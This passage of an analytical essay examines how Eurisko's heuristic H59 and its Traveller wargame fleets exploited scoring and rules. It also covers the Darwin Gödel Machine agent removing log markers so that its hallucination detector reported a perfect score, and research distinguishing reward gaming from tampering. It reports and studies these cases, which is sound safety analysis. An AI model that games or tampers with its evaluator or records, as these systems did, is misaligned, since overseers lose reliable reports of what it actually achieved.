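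The risk returns when a system can change more of itself. Ren and colleagues divide self-improving agents into those that update the underlying model and those that update its scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. They also sort methods by the source of the improvement signal, which may be the system's own evaluation or its experience of an outside environment. The risk of parasitic rules depends more on the source of the signal than on which part changes. A system that can edit its prompts and tools has little opportunity to gain undeserved credit if it cannot change its score or any of the records the score is based on.

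The survey also describes two older defences that Schmidhuber developed. One is the success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which undoes a self-modification unless the system has earned reward faster since making it. Suppose a system has averaged 2 points an hour over its whole life, 3 since its first change and 2.5 since its second. The algorithm keeps the first change and reverses the second, because the system has earned reward more slowly since the second change than since the first.

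H59's false entries would not have helped it under this test, since they did nothing to increase reward from outside. A rule added just before another rule led to a major discovery could still have survived by luck, because the algorithm measures what happens after a change, whether or not the change caused it.

Schmidhuber's second defence, the Gödel Machine (2003), is stricter. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the machine rewrites its own code only when it can prove mathematically that the change will increase its expected utility. A parasitic rule could not be accepted merely because it appeared at the right time. But such proofs are extremely hard to find for realistic programs, so the defence excludes most useful changes along with the bad ones.

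The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the proof with a test. It is a coding agent, built on language models, that modifies its own code. Each new version attempts a set of programming tasks, and the system keeps an archive of versions that it uses to make new ones. Scores on these tasks rose substantially over successive versions.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the system to reduce how often the agent falsely claimed to have used a tool, such as a program for running tests. They scored each version of the agent with a detector that looked for certain markers in its logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, which disabled the detector and left the fault in place. The researchers called this objective hacking.

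H59 added a false entry to a record, and the coding agent removed true ones. In both cases the scoring formula did not change, and the score rose because the system could edit the formula's inputs. Protecting the detector was not enough when the agent could still change the code that produced the detector's evidence. However, the coding agent did not take credit for another rule's work, so its case is evaluator tampering rather than parasitism.

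### When the evaluator has to change

The safest arrangement so far is a fixed evaluator, with the system unable to alter either the evaluator or its input records. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that this arrangement limits what a system can discover. They think AI has advanced fastest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where an automatic check can quickly accept or reject a result. They use the term "verifier gap" for the difficulty of judging a new concept whose value may show only after people or machines have used it for a while.

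They distinguish two forms of the difficulty. In the first, the standard is clear but the answer is slow or expensive to get, as when a drug needs years of clinical trials. In the second, the present evaluator can't measure a new concept's value at all, because the tasks that would justify the concept can't be stated without it. Their examples of such concepts include entropy, the gene and the algorithm.

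Cao and Yang offer a test for whether a concept is worth adding to a system's vocabulary. The concept's definition and the solutions that use it must together be shorter than the solutions without it. The concept must also let the system solve some task that it could not otherwise solve within its search budget.

The two conditions do not work well together as written. Cao and Yang count the length of a missing solution as infinite. If the concept solves a previously unsolvable task and leaves none unsolved, the total is infinite without it and finite with it, so a definition of any length passes the first condition. The first condition restricts definitions only if it is applied to tasks that were already solvable.

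Suppose a new concept takes 20 symbols to define and shortens each solution from 30 symbols to 25.

| Number of tasks | Total length without the concept | Total length with the concept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 95 | reject |
| 10 | 300 | 270 | keep |

An evaluator given only the first three tasks will reject a concept that would have proved worth keeping by the fifth. The problem is harder when the other seven tasks can't be written down until someone has kept the concept.

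Eurisko extended its own vocabulary in a limited way. When it worked on microchip design, the Parts slot became overcrowded because some devices had hundreds of parts. One of Eurisko's rules was to look for narrower slots to replace any slot that had about three times as many entries as the average. Eurisko split Parts into separate slots for gates, wires and other components. Lenat considered this kind of change rare but among the most important things the program could do in the long run. However, the rule that prompted the split measured overcrowding and could not estimate what the new slots would later make possible.

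Miller and Drexler's market offers a way to handle the first form of the verifier gap, because an internal investor can fund a rule for as long as its money lasts and get paid when the result arrives. The second form is harder for a market to handle, because people outside it don't yet know that the result is worth paying for.

Cao and Yang suggest that open-ended systems may need populations that keep apparently useless concepts until a use for them appears, much as curiosity-driven researchers do in human science. They propose this as a research direction and report no experiment on it. They don't discuss parasitic rules, but such a population would keep those too. Rerunning the system without a parasitic rule would not distinguish it from a concept that will be useful later, because removing either one makes no difference to current results.

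## The Traveller fleets of 1981 and 1982

Eurisko could edit its own units, including the ones that described the wargame, but it could not change the tournament. Its fleets had to beat human players under the published rules, which directors enforced. The fleets won because of how their ships were designed, and most of the designs' strange features exploited specific rules.

### The game

TCS is part of Traveller, a family of science-fiction games from Game Designers' Workshop, a publisher in Normal, Illinois. Each player designs a fleet of spaceships on paper with a budget of one trillion credits, then uses it to fight another player's fleet. The publisher ran the national tournament at Origins, a games convention held on the 4 July weekend. The tournament had six knockout rounds, and each winner's fleet returned to full strength before the next round.

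A player first designs individual ships. Thicker armour adds weight, a heavier ship needs bigger engines, and bigger engines need more fuel. Agility measures how well a ship can dodge. The largest weapon is the spinal mount, a gun that can destroy another ship with one shot. The player then combines the ships into a fleet that must meet further conditions.

In the forum thread *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a Traveller player, collins355, reposted the winning fleet's specifications, which first appeared in the game's own magazine. A reply quotes the limits for that year. Ships could use nothing above technology level 12, and the fleet could have at most 200 pilots. It had to be able to make an interstellar jump of a certain length and refuel by skimming gas from giant planets. Lenat says a fleet could have at most 100 ships. The quoted limits contain no such cap, but 200 pilots would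 allow exactly 100 ships if each ship needed two.

Battles consist of simultaneous exchanges of fire. Each side puts some ships in a front line and can hold others in reserve. Lenat considered most battles tactically trivial because the two fleets' designs largely determined the result. That suited Eurisko, which could work on the designs in advance.

Lenat counted about 50 parameters per ship, most with about ten possible values, which gives roughly 10^50 designs before excluding the illegal ones. A fleet could contain up to 100 different designs. The game's designers had looked for the best fleet with linear programming, a method for finding the best mix of quantities under a set of limits. They arrived at a fleet of about 20 huge ships, and most players at the tournament brought something similar.

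### How Eurisko searched for a fleet

The 146 units Lenat typed in covered weapons, armour, kinds of damage and the battle itself. The three heuristics he added for the game managed the simulated battles. One checked whether a battle had ended. Another projected the winner if the balance of strength kept moving in the same direction. The third declared a draw if the two sides' strengths stayed about the same for several rounds.

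Eurisko's unit for playing a fleet battle had no examples, so one of the program's general heuristics started the search by adding a task to find some. To produce one, the program had to design fleets and then simulate a battle between them.

Lenat supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, close to the one the game's designers recommended. Each ship was fairly fast, had moderate armour, and carried one spinal weapon and some small ones. Eurisko then mutated the number of ships, their size and their weapons. It used the game's rules and formulas to avoid or discard illegal fleets before running a simulation.

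Mutations were random at first. After each battle, Eurisko tried to work out why the winner had won:

1. It listed the differences between the two fleets.
2. It wrote several candidate design rules, each of which would have favoured the winner.
3. It tested these rules against its records of earlier battles.
4. If more than one rule survived, it designed a new fleet for each, following that rule and breaking the others, and simulated more battles.

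Suppose the winning fleet had both thicker armour and more ships. Either difference could explain the victory. Eurisko could separate them by setting a fleet with thicker armour but fewer ships against one with more ships but thinner armour.

Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Eurisko then kept all the competing rules but lowered their Worth, and tried a very different fleet. Lenat compared these cases to local maxima, which are designs that no small change can improve even though a better one exists.

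The surviving rules guided later mutations, so the search became less random as it went on. Fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. Agility gradually fell to make room for the armour, and large numbers of small missile weapons replaced most of the spinal guns. Lenat also steered the search by regularly pruning the rules, and he credited himself with 60 per cent of the win.

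By the time Lenat wrote his paper in 1982, Eurisko had spent 1300 hours of processor time on Traveller. Johnson reports some 10,000 simulated battles before the first tournament, each lasting between 2 and 30 minutes. The figures are compatible if the average battle took less than eight minutes. Ten thousand battles could cover only a tiny part of the possible designs, so the search depended heavily on what it learned from each one.

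### The fleet that won in 1981

The published listing describes 96 ships in six classes:

| Class | Number | Tons | Agility | Price each (billion credits) | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 2 | 13.0 | armoured missile ship |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 4 | 17.6 | fuel tender |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 0 | 22.3 | ship with a large meson gun |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 0 | 27.8 | killer of small, agile ships |
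| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 6 | 0.9 | small ship that is very hard to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0 | 0.1 | small fighter |

The ten smallest ships travelled inside larger ones. Each Garter had room for a Wasp, and each Queller had room for a Wasp and a Bee.

The 75 main ships accounted for about four fifths of the fleet's listed price. Each had a cheap hull made from a hollowed-out asteroid, heavy armour, and dozens of small weapons, mostly missiles.

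The listed prices add up to about 1.23 trillion credits, which is over the budget. If every ship after the first in its class cost 20 per cent less, the total would be 998 billion. That is so close to the budget that such a discount probably applied.

Eurisko drew a general rule from its simulations that Lenat calls the "nearly extreme" heuristic. For almost all TCS design decisions, the rule recommended a solution close to an extreme but not at it. The final fleet had 96 ships instead of the maximum 100. The main ships had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum, and one weapon of each minor type instead of none or many.

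Eurisko also had a more general heuristic for studying extreme cases, the one that had led AM to the prime numbers. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) attributes the program's early interest in ships with extreme values for armour, agility and variety of weapons to this heuristic. The nearly extreme rule refined it and suited a game with many cut-offs. According to a reply in the listing's thread, ships in the main size class weigh from 10,000 tons up to just under 20,000, and anything larger is easier to hit. The Cisor weighed 19,980 tons, 20 tons below that limit.

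One ship in the fleet came from an accident rather than gradual improvement. In one simulated battle, a bad fleet happened to include a tiny, very agile ship, which Lenat calls a lifeboat. The other side destroyed everything else but, round after round, could not hit the lifeboat. Eurisko then made it a rule to include one such ship in the fleet.

Another rule then searched for a ship that could destroy a lifeboat, in case an opponent had one too. It found the Queller in the listing, which was slow and clumsy but had the best available targeting computer and a single enormous particle accelerator. Players usually ignored that weapon because it did little damage to armoured ships, but it was very easy to aim.

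Lenat's descriptions of the specialist ships do not exactly match the listing. He describes the lifeboat as unarmoured and unarmed, but the Wasp has the same armour rating as the main ships and carries missiles. He also says the lifeboat-killer had no armour, while the Queller has substantial armour in the listing. His account of the main ships, including their single laser, matches the listing better.

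### Why 75 weak ships beat 20 strong ones

Lenat describes a battle against a typical fleet of 20 large ships. These are the numbers left after each exchange:

| | Eurisko's ships | Enemy ships |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 96 | 20 |
| After exchange 1 | 81 | 15 |
| After exchange 2 | 70 | 11 |
| After exchange 4 | 46 | 1 |
| After exchange 5 | not stated | 0 |

He gives no separate figures for the third exchange. Eurisko's specialist ships stayed out of the fighting, so only the 75 main ships fired at the start. That leaves 60 main ships after the first exchange, 49 after the second and 25 after the fourth.

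The losses per ship firing were as follows:

| Exchange | Enemy ships firing | Eurisko ships sunk per enemy ship firing | Eurisko ships firing | Enemy ships sunk per Eurisko ship firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.75 | 75 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.73 | 60 | 0.07 |
| 3 and 4 combined | 12 to 22 | 1.1 to 2.0 | 74 to 98 | 0.10 to 0.14 |

The last row counts a ship twice if it fired in both exchanges. It gives ranges because the losses in the third exchange could have been anywhere between none and all of the combined total.

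In the first exchange, each enemy ship destroyed about as many ships as 11 of Eurisko's did. But Eurisko had almost four times as many ships firing, and its ships were cheap. Assuming the opponent divided a trillion credits equally among 20 ships, each cost 50 billion. With the discount, Eurisko's 15 lost ships cost about 156 billion, while the enemy's five cost 250 billion. The opponent gained little by using a spinal gun that could destroy a 50-billion-credit ship on one that cost about 10 billion.

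In *Eurisko and TCS*, a thread on another Traveller forum, Pete attributes the result to Lanchester's law, a model of combat from the First World War. In the law's best-known form, a side's strength is the killing power of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force both deals more damage and has more units to absorb it.

At the rates in the first exchange, the enemy's strength is 0.75 × 20², or 300, and the strength of Eurisko's main ships is 5/75 × 75², or 375. The model therefore predicts a win for Eurisko, though not by a large margin. Eurisko would have broken even with about 67 main ships of the same kind.

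This may also be why the game designers' model recommended 20 large ships. A linear program would normally give each additional ship the same value, so it would leave out the growing advantage of numbers. Lenat doesn't describe the model in enough detail to confirm this.

The later exchanges are harder to explain. Eurisko lost 24 ships in the third and fourth exchanges combined. At most 11 enemy ships fired in each, so each enemy ship that fired must have sunk more than one ship per exchange on average, compared with about three quarters of a ship earlier. If the earlier rates had continued, Eurisko would have had about 56 ships left after four exchanges, and the enemy five.

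Both sides' rates rose by at least half, perhaps because earlier hits had damaged many ships without sinking them, leaving them easier to destroy. The enemy ships also carried many secondary weapons, so they may have been able to sink more than one target at a time. Lenat doesn't comment on the change, and several of the losses he gives are approximate.

He calls this sequence the most common in the tournament, but by his own account only the first battle could have lasted that long. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing, and later opponents gave up in the first or second exchange. Johnson describes the first battle the same way, with 50 of Eurisko's ships and 19 of the opponent's sunk after four rounds.

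### The loopholes in the 1981 rules

Building many cheap ships was a good strategy that did not depend on an obvious mistake in the rules. Other features of the fleet depended on rules whose effects would make little sense in a real war.

**Crew losses.** A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Lenat says that Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, enough to fight normally, and a second left 10. With only 99 or 100 people on board, the first hit would have left 10.

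The listing does not contain this design. Its main ship has a crew of 131 and 35 marines, and no other class has a crew of 101. The first hit would also reduce a crew of 131 to 100, so the same trick would work if the ship needed no more than 100 people. The listing does not give a minimum crew. If the 131 includes the marines, 96 people are left to run the ship, which is within that limit, but if all 131 were necessary, the first hit would leave the ship 31 short. Lenat may have simplified the numbers or taken them from another design.

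Most of Eurisko's ships carried one laser among about 50 groups of weapons. Lenat says the laser was there to absorb damage rather than to fight, and he attributes this to the game's unrealistic way of assigning damage to ships. He doesn't explain the rule. It could have worked this way if the game assigned a hit to a type of weapon before taking into account how many of each type the ship had. A single laser could then take a hit that would otherwise have reduced the ship's missile fire.

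The Traveller rules let a player withdraw damaged ships from the front line and repair them, provided that something stayed in front. If the enemy could not hit a lifeboat, one lifeboat could stay in front alone until the repairs were done. The rest of the fleet would then return and start the battle again.

This would let Eurisko try again after almost any losing position. If it had only a 20 per cent chance of winning each attempt, it would have a 67 per cent chance of winning at least once in five attempts and an 89 per cent chance in ten. These figures assume that both sides could repair all damage between attempts and that Eurisko withdrew before losing any ships, since repairs would not bring back sunk ships.

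Lenat needed this threat only in the final. His opponent also had heavily armoured ships with few large weapons, but no fast ships and nothing that could hit one. Lenat explained that he could keep withdrawing, repairing and restarting the battle until he was winning. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered without fighting. Pete thought the main fleet followed the rules fairly, but he considered the lifeboat tactic "way over the line".

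**Warships as fuel tenders.** Part of the fleet had to be able to refuel it. In Lenat's version of the rule, a minimum fraction of the tonnage had to stay out of the battle as fuel tenders. He and Eurisko used warships as the tenders. When front-line ships were moderately damaged, they swapped places with the fresh warships behind them. The rules allowed the swap, but other players had used it only when they had little left except tenders.

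The rule quoted in the listing's thread is slightly different. At least 10 per cent of the fleet's fuel had to be in ships that could collect more from a giant planet, which required a streamlined hull. Only the Garters and Quellers had one. The four Garters held about 6 per cent of the fuel in the fleet's internal tanks, which was not enough alone, and the three Quellers brought the total to 13 per cent. If the fuel in external tanks also counted, the figures would be 5 and 11 per cent. Either way, the fleet needed some of its warships to count as refuelling ships, which broadly supports Lenat's account.

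Fighters normally reached a battle inside a carrier. Lenat describes fighters that had just enough travel and launching equipment to transport themselves, then dropped it so they could fight without the extra weight. Eurisko found the idea more or less by accident and did not recognise its value.

No fighter in the listing worked this way, but the main warships did something similar. Each could carry external drop tanks holding 5,550 tons of fuel, ten times as much as its internal tanks. Its agility was 1 with the drop tanks and 2 without them. A ship could therefore use the extra fuel to reach the battle, then drop the tanks and fight without their weight, at the risk of being unable to leave.

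Players still disagree about whether this met the travel requirement. One participant in Pete's thread calls it drop-tank abuse and thinks the directors should have disqualified the fleet. Another quotes the rule, which required the fleet to be capable of the jump and did not mention a return journey.

### The new rules and the fleet of 1982

The directors changed the rules after the first tournament, and several changes were aimed at Eurisko's tactics:

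| Tactic in 1981 | Change |
|---|---|
| Repairing the fleet behind a lifeboat | repairs to damaged ships banned for 1982 |
| Swapping damaged ships with fresh ones | swaps no longer immediate in 1982 |
| Fighters that dropped their travel equipment | design banned for 1982 |
| Warships with drop tanks | drop tanks due to be banned for 1983 |

Lenat told Johnson that the directors announced the final rules only about a week before the event. In 1981 that would not have been enough time to find a good fleet. Many of the old designs were now illegal or useless, but most of Eurisko's general heuristics about the game still applied. The nearly extreme rule, for example, soon led to a ship with strong weapons and practically no defence.

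Unlike the first fleet, the second consisted mostly of very fast ships with no armour. It still had no large weapons, even though the new rules had made them much cheaper. Experienced players jeered at both fleets, according to Lenat, but the second also won. In the final, the opponent resigned without firing when faced with the fleet's ships that had strong weapons and almost no defence.

There is much less evidence for this fleet than for the first. Pete searched for its specifications and found none, so its ships and prices cannot be compared with Lenat's description. His theory, which he called highly speculative, was that the ships carried many short-range weapons and used their agility to choose the distance at which they fought.

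Lenat wrote in 1982 that he looked forward to redesigning the fleet for the following year. He did not enter in 1983, and he later told Johnson that the organisers had asked him not to come back and said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again.

### The ship that sank itself

The best-known story about the second fleet is that its damaged ships destroyed themselves. Lenat told it in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, which the journal received in August 1982, the month after the tournament. He writes that the rule changes introduced more loopholes than they removed, and that one of the new ones involved a ship that, when damaged, fired on itself and sank "so as not to reduce the overall fleet agility".

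The benefit depends on how the game calculated fleet agility, which Lenat doesn't explain. Suppose a fleet has 50 ships with an agility of 6, and damage reduces one of them to 2. If fleet agility is that of the least agile ship, it falls from 6 to 2, and sinking the damaged ship restores it to 6. If fleet agility is an average, it falls only to 5.92, and sinking the ship would hardly ever be worthwhile.

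A player in Pete's thread objects that the ordinary rules did not let players scuttle their ships, so the tournament must have had special rules or a ruling by the referee. Pete also thought it sounded like a decision made at the tournament. Lenat's wording suggests that the ship may instead have fired on itself. That would require a rule letting a ship target any ship, including itself, and nobody in the thread quotes one.

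Lenat tells the story while discussing R7, the heuristic that turned multiplication into squaring in AM. Given an operation f(a, b) on two inputs of the same kind, R7 proposes studying f(a, a). In his 1982 paper on heuristics, Lenat applies R7 to killing and gets suicide.

Applied to the wargame, the steps would be:

1. Firing is an operation with two inputs, the ship that fires and the ship it fires at.
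2. Both inputs are ships, so R7 applies.
3. Making them the same gives a ship that fires at itself.
4. Simulated battles show that doing this to a damaged ship can raise the fleet's agility.

Eurisko could also derive R7 from a more general heuristic, which looked for two slots on a unit that could hold the same type of value and wrote a new rule to study cases where the values were equal. It produced R7 when the slots were the two inputs of a function. When they were an input and the output, it produced a rule to look for fixed points, which are values that a function leaves unchanged.

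But Lenat never says that R7 produced the self-sinking ship. He directly connects the rule to two other ideas: a fighter that transports itself is its own carrier, and a warship in reserve is its own fuel tender. The self-sinking ship appears at the end of his discussion of the tenders, as an example of what the new rules made possible. It fits R7 so well that the connection is probably right, but the only evidence for it is where the ship appears in the paper. Even for the tenders, Lenat wrote that R7 "caused us to consider" the idea, which leaves unclear whether he or the program applied the rule.

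## Which of these exploits count as gaming

Both H59 and the fleets appear in *Goal Misgeneralisation*, an online list of AI systems that met a stated objective in an unintended way. Each entry gives the intended goal and the faulty goal that the system pursued. For H59, the intended goal was to discover valuable heuristics, and the faulty one was to maximise the Worth of heuristics attributed to the program. For the fleets, the intended goal was to win TCS games within the "spirit of the game", and the faulty one was simply to win them.

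Lenat wrote that "our goal was to win the tournament, not break new ground in real warfare", and he never mentions the spirit of the game as a goal. Without the entry's added phrase about that spirit, the intended goal and the faulty goal are the same, and the fleets met both. The entry also wrongly describes the fleet as a very large number of stationary and defenceless ships. The main ships of 1981 had heavy armour, and most of the 1982 ships were very fast.

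*Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list, defines gaming as a solution that literally satisfies the stated objective but fails to solve the problem as the designer intended. It describes the category as somewhat vague and limits it to clear hacks, excluding solutions that are merely poor. Lenat is the only designer to consider for H59, since he both built the scoring system and ran the program. The fleets involve both the game's publisher, which wrote the rules that decided who won, and Lenat, who set out to win under them.

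### Three questions about an exploit

To judge whether an exploit counts as gaming, it helps to ask whose intention it defeated, whether the score still tracked the operator's goal, and whether the system changed the scoring or only what was being scored. The operator is the person who runs the system to get something from it, in this case Lenat.

Designers can expect players to do one thing without intending to rule out the alternatives. The TCS designers expected fleets of about 20 large ships because their own calculations favoured them, but nothing suggests that they wanted to stop players from building small ones. But they presumably meant the repair rule to let damaged ships return to a battle, not to let a losing fleet restart the battle until it won.

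*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) builds the comparison between score and goal into a set of test environments for learning agents. The agent sees a reward, and a performance function hidden from the agent measures the behaviour the researchers want. If the two differ, the specification is at fault. Lenat had no hidden score, so the only evidence of his goal is what he wrote about it and how he reacted to the results.

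*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. For example, the video game *Super Mario World* lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which an agent could in theory use to give itself a higher score. This would be tampering even though the game allows every move involved.

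It isn't always clear what belongs to the scoring process. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that tampers with the program that computes its reward, or with that program's output. H59 instead changed a list that the scoring process read. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes another unclear case, in which language models manipulate users into giving favourable feedback. The paper calls this gaming because the models exploited a flaw in the users' feedback without changing the users in any deep or lasting way, but it notes that the behaviour could also be framed mathematically as tampering.

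H59's exploit is better described as tampering than as gaming. The list of discoverers was supposed to record what had happened, and the scores depended on that record being accurate. Lenat's remedy supports this description, since he mentions only code that the rules could not modify, not a new scoring formula.

Sorting exploits by remedy would group H59 with the fleets. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates exploits of a flawed reward, which generally require a new reward, from exploits of a loosely constrained environment, which usually require bug fixes or extra constraints, though it calls the boundary fuzzy. Lenat restricted what rules could do, and the TCS directors restricted what players could do. As far as the record goes, neither changed what counted as success. Of the two exploits, only H59 defeated the purpose of the person running the program.

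H59 still counts as gaming under the online list's broader definition, which doesn't depend on how a system got its score. The rule reached a score of 999 without giving Lenat the useful heuristic he wanted.

Eurisko scored its fleets in simulated battles, but Lenat's goal was to win real ones. If he had mistyped a table and made missiles hit twice as often in the simulation as under the published rules, a fleet full of missiles might have scored well but lost at the convention. Eurisko would then have gamed Lenat's specification. In fact, its fleets won a six-round knockout two years running, so the simulation was evidently a good enough guide to the tournament.

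### The case for good play

TCS had published rules, the same budget for every entrant, and directors who could reject an illegal fleet. The directors let Lenat's fleet compete, and when it won they let the result stand but changed the rules for the next year. Organisers respond this way to a legal win that they wish they had prevented. Fleet designs decide most battles in TCS, so working out what the rules favour is most of the skill.

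The runner-up in 1981 had a fleet similar to Eurisko's, though Lenat calls it less extreme. He doesn't say how its owner designed it. If the owner did so without a program like Eurisko, an ordinary skilled player could find the general approach.

By Lenat's account, most other entrants had applied analogues of real-life rules and so built reasonable fleets of the kind the publisher anticipated. The game's rules didn't require this. The New Yorker article quoted in *How David Beats Goliath* describes a similar habit in basketball, where weak teams played in a way that let strong teams easily use their strengths, as if everyone had agreed on how the game ought to be played. A team that gives up such a habit isn't cheating.

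It is hard to appeal to the spirit of the game because players disagree about what it is. In the forum thread *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, one contributor says that most players came to role-play, while Lenat had a "Munchkin" approach, a gamers' term for playing to win at the expense of everything else. Another compares the fleets to IBM's Watson, the computer that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and complains that Watson's mechanical buzzer gave it an advantage contrary to the spirit of the quiz, but admits that ringing in quickly is arguably part of that spirit.

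Lenat's research aims are also a reason to take this view. He wanted a large search space that people had not explored much, and he thought the unrealistic rules would help, because any 100-page model of the world is bound to be incomplete and have rough edges. DeepMind (2020) describes the same attitude in tests of learning algorithms. If the purpose is to find out whether an algorithm can achieve a given objective, using a loophole doesn't matter. It may even be a good sign, since the agent has found a new way to do what it was told.

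These arguments show that Eurisko did not game Lenat's specification. They are a weaker defence against the publisher's complaint, at least for tricks like the endless repairs, which probably defeated the purpose of a rule.

### The same fleet as a naval design

TCS was also a model of warfare, but people could learn little about warfare from the fleets. Lenat wrote that Eurisko had uncovered anomalies and "unrealistic loopholes" rather than fundamental rules of ship design, and that most of its findings concerned the fine structure of the TCS rules. In his example, adding two people to a crew of 99 meant that the first crew hit caused the loss of 1 person instead of 89, and no real weapon works like that.

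If a navy had used TCS to choose ships for a real war, Eurisko could have run the same search through the same simulated battles and arrived at the same fleet. This time it would have been specification gaming, because the purpose of the search would have been to find ships that survived real attacks.

DeepMind makes a similar point about a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one but flipped the red block over instead. According to *Goal Misgeneralisation*, the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, which flipping the block also raises. Flipping the block is an ingenious solution when the task is only a test of the algorithm, but it is a problem for anyone who wants the blocks stacked.

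Lenat thought Eurisko found the loopholes partly because it had no common sense, and so had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like. The human entrants' ideas about real war acted as an unwritten constraint that kept their fleets closer to designs for which the rules made some sense. This constraint was a disadvantage in the tournament but would have been useful to a real navy.

He also noted that a program with a Newtonian simulator might discover Newton's laws, or Lagrange's reformulation of them, but never Einstein's. The crew trick suggests a second limit on discovery by simulation. A program can also discover the simulator's mistakes, and it cannot tell them from facts about the world without another source of information.

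Eurisko's work on microchips was closer to the navy's situation, because the aim was a circuit that people could build. Lenat's group had an outside expert, James Gibbons of Stanford, who was to find ways to build interesting designs in hardware. Johnson thought one design, a new memory cell, might be of limited use, since Lenat said its most efficient form was on the surface of a Möbius strip, a loop with a half twist. The same project produced a simple device that computes two logical functions at once, which the group made the basic building block of its three-dimensional chip designs. So a search through an imperfect model can turn up good ideas as well as oddities, but someone with knowledge from outside the model has to sort them.

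### Faster Lisp, and sometimes wrong Lisp

Lenat also gave Eurisko units for about 200 common functions of Interlisp, the dialect of Lisp he was using. He wanted the program to improve Lisp code, including its own. Four of the functions matter here:

- EQ checks whether two values are the same object in the computer's memory.
- EQUAL checks whether two values have the same contents, even if they are separate copies.
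- APPEND joins two lists by copying the first and attaching the second to the copy.
- NCONC joins two lists by altering the end of the first one, without making a copy.

Lenat had not told the program how EQ and EQUAL were related. It collected examples of each and correctly conjectured that EQ was a narrower version of EQUAL. Trying EQ before EQUAL is safe because whenever EQ is true, EQUAL is too. This change exposed the speed bug in Interlisp-D, the version for Xerox's machines. Running time was the right thing to measure, since the answers stayed the same and the repair made EQUAL faster for all its users.

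Replacing EQUAL with EQ altogether is riskier. If a program makes the list (A B) twice, EQUAL treats the two lists as the same and EQ does not, so a search that relied on EQ could miss a match. Eurisko made such replacements under a very general rule: if one function can often be used in place of another and needs fewer resources, use it wherever possible. The rule is flawed because a function that can often replace another can't always do so. Lenat had chosen between the two tests fairly carefully, so most of the substitutions of EQ in Eurisko's own code were bugs, although a few were improvements.

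NCONC can cause an error that is harder to notice. Suppose X is the list (A B) and Y is (C D). Both functions return (A B C D), but NCONC also changes X itself to (A B C D), so any other part of the program that still needs the old X will go wrong. A test that compared only the returned lists would miss this change, and Eurisko could easily have missed it too, because it compared procedures by their answers on sample inputs.

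Both substitutions sacrificed correctness for speed. Lenat wanted code that was faster and still worked, so a score based on time alone would have rewarded some changes that he didn't want. That has the structure of specification gaming, without any tampering. But Lenat doesn't say how much Worth the substitutions earned, or whether they kept it once the code had failed. He reports that Eurisko later defined a class of functions that were fast but dangerous, which he considered a useful concept for Interlisp programmers, so the program had evidently registered the danger in some form. The substitutions therefore look more like ordinary trial and error than clear hacks.

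Eurisko's work in Lisp also included a case of harm without gaming. The program defined the set of structures that could be EQUAL without being EQ, then took everything outside that set, which left atoms, Lisp's indivisible items, such as symbols. With this concept, it could wreck its own Lisp environment by overwriting data attached to atoms. Lenat found this hard to prevent, but he mentions no score that rose as a result.

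### The threat that Lenat made himself

The endless-repair threat is harder to classify because a person carried out the last step. In the 1981 final, no ship fired, and Lenat himself told his opponent that the fleet could keep repairing itself behind a lifeboat.

Eurisko's search produced the lifeboat, but the simulations may never have rewarded the trick that won the final. Because the program scored a stalemate as a draw, a lone lifeboat that nobody could hit would only have saved its side from defeat. Lenat called such ships "stalemate guarantors". Turning the draw into a win also required the repair rule. Lenat doesn't say whether the simulations included repairs between attempts, or whether he or Eurisko worked out the full cycle. He says the program recognised the significance of most of its innovations and that he recognised the significance of the rest.

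Whoever worked it out, the threat served the goal of Lenat, who was the operator and made the threat himself. Only the rule-writers, who banned repairs the following year, and perhaps the opponent had grounds for complaint. The threat is best described as a human player's use of a loophole, with a ship that a program had supplied. Even if it was unsporting, it wasn't a case of Eurisko gaming its specification.

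The table sets these cases against the three questions and includes the imaginary navy for comparison.

| Case | Whose intention did it defeat? | Did the score track the operator's goal? | What did the system change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H59 | Lenat's | No | The record behind the scores |
| Many cheap ships | Nobody's, though it upset the designers' forecast | Yes | Only the fleet |
| Crew of 101 | The rule-writers', probably | Yes | Only the fleet |
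| Endless-repair threat | The rule-writers' | Yes, since it won the final | Only the fleet; Lenat made the threat |
| The 1981 fleet chosen for a real war (imaginary) | The navy's | No | Only the fleet |
| EQ tried before EQUAL | Nobody's | Yes | Only the Lisp code |
| EQ for EQUAL, NCONC for APPEND | Lenat's, where the code broke | Partly: it measured speed but not correctness | Only the Lisp code |
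| Overwriting data attached to atoms | Lenat's | No score reported | The Lisp environment |

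## How far the record can be trusted

Most of what people know about Eurisko comes from Lenat. He built the program, ran it, chose which results to publish and played its fleets at the tournaments. He was frank about some unflattering facts, including how much he had helped the program, but outsiders could not check his account while he kept the program private.

### What other people recorded

The best independent evidence concerns the first tournament. Lenat cites Wiseman's report of the 1981 results in the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, the game publisher's magazine. Mark Clark, a player who took part in the 1995 mailing-list discussion *HG Starships* (Munn, Clark and colleagues), found the winning fleet on pages 38 and 39 of issue 10. He reported that the magazine called it the "most unique" fleet and did not mention a computer.

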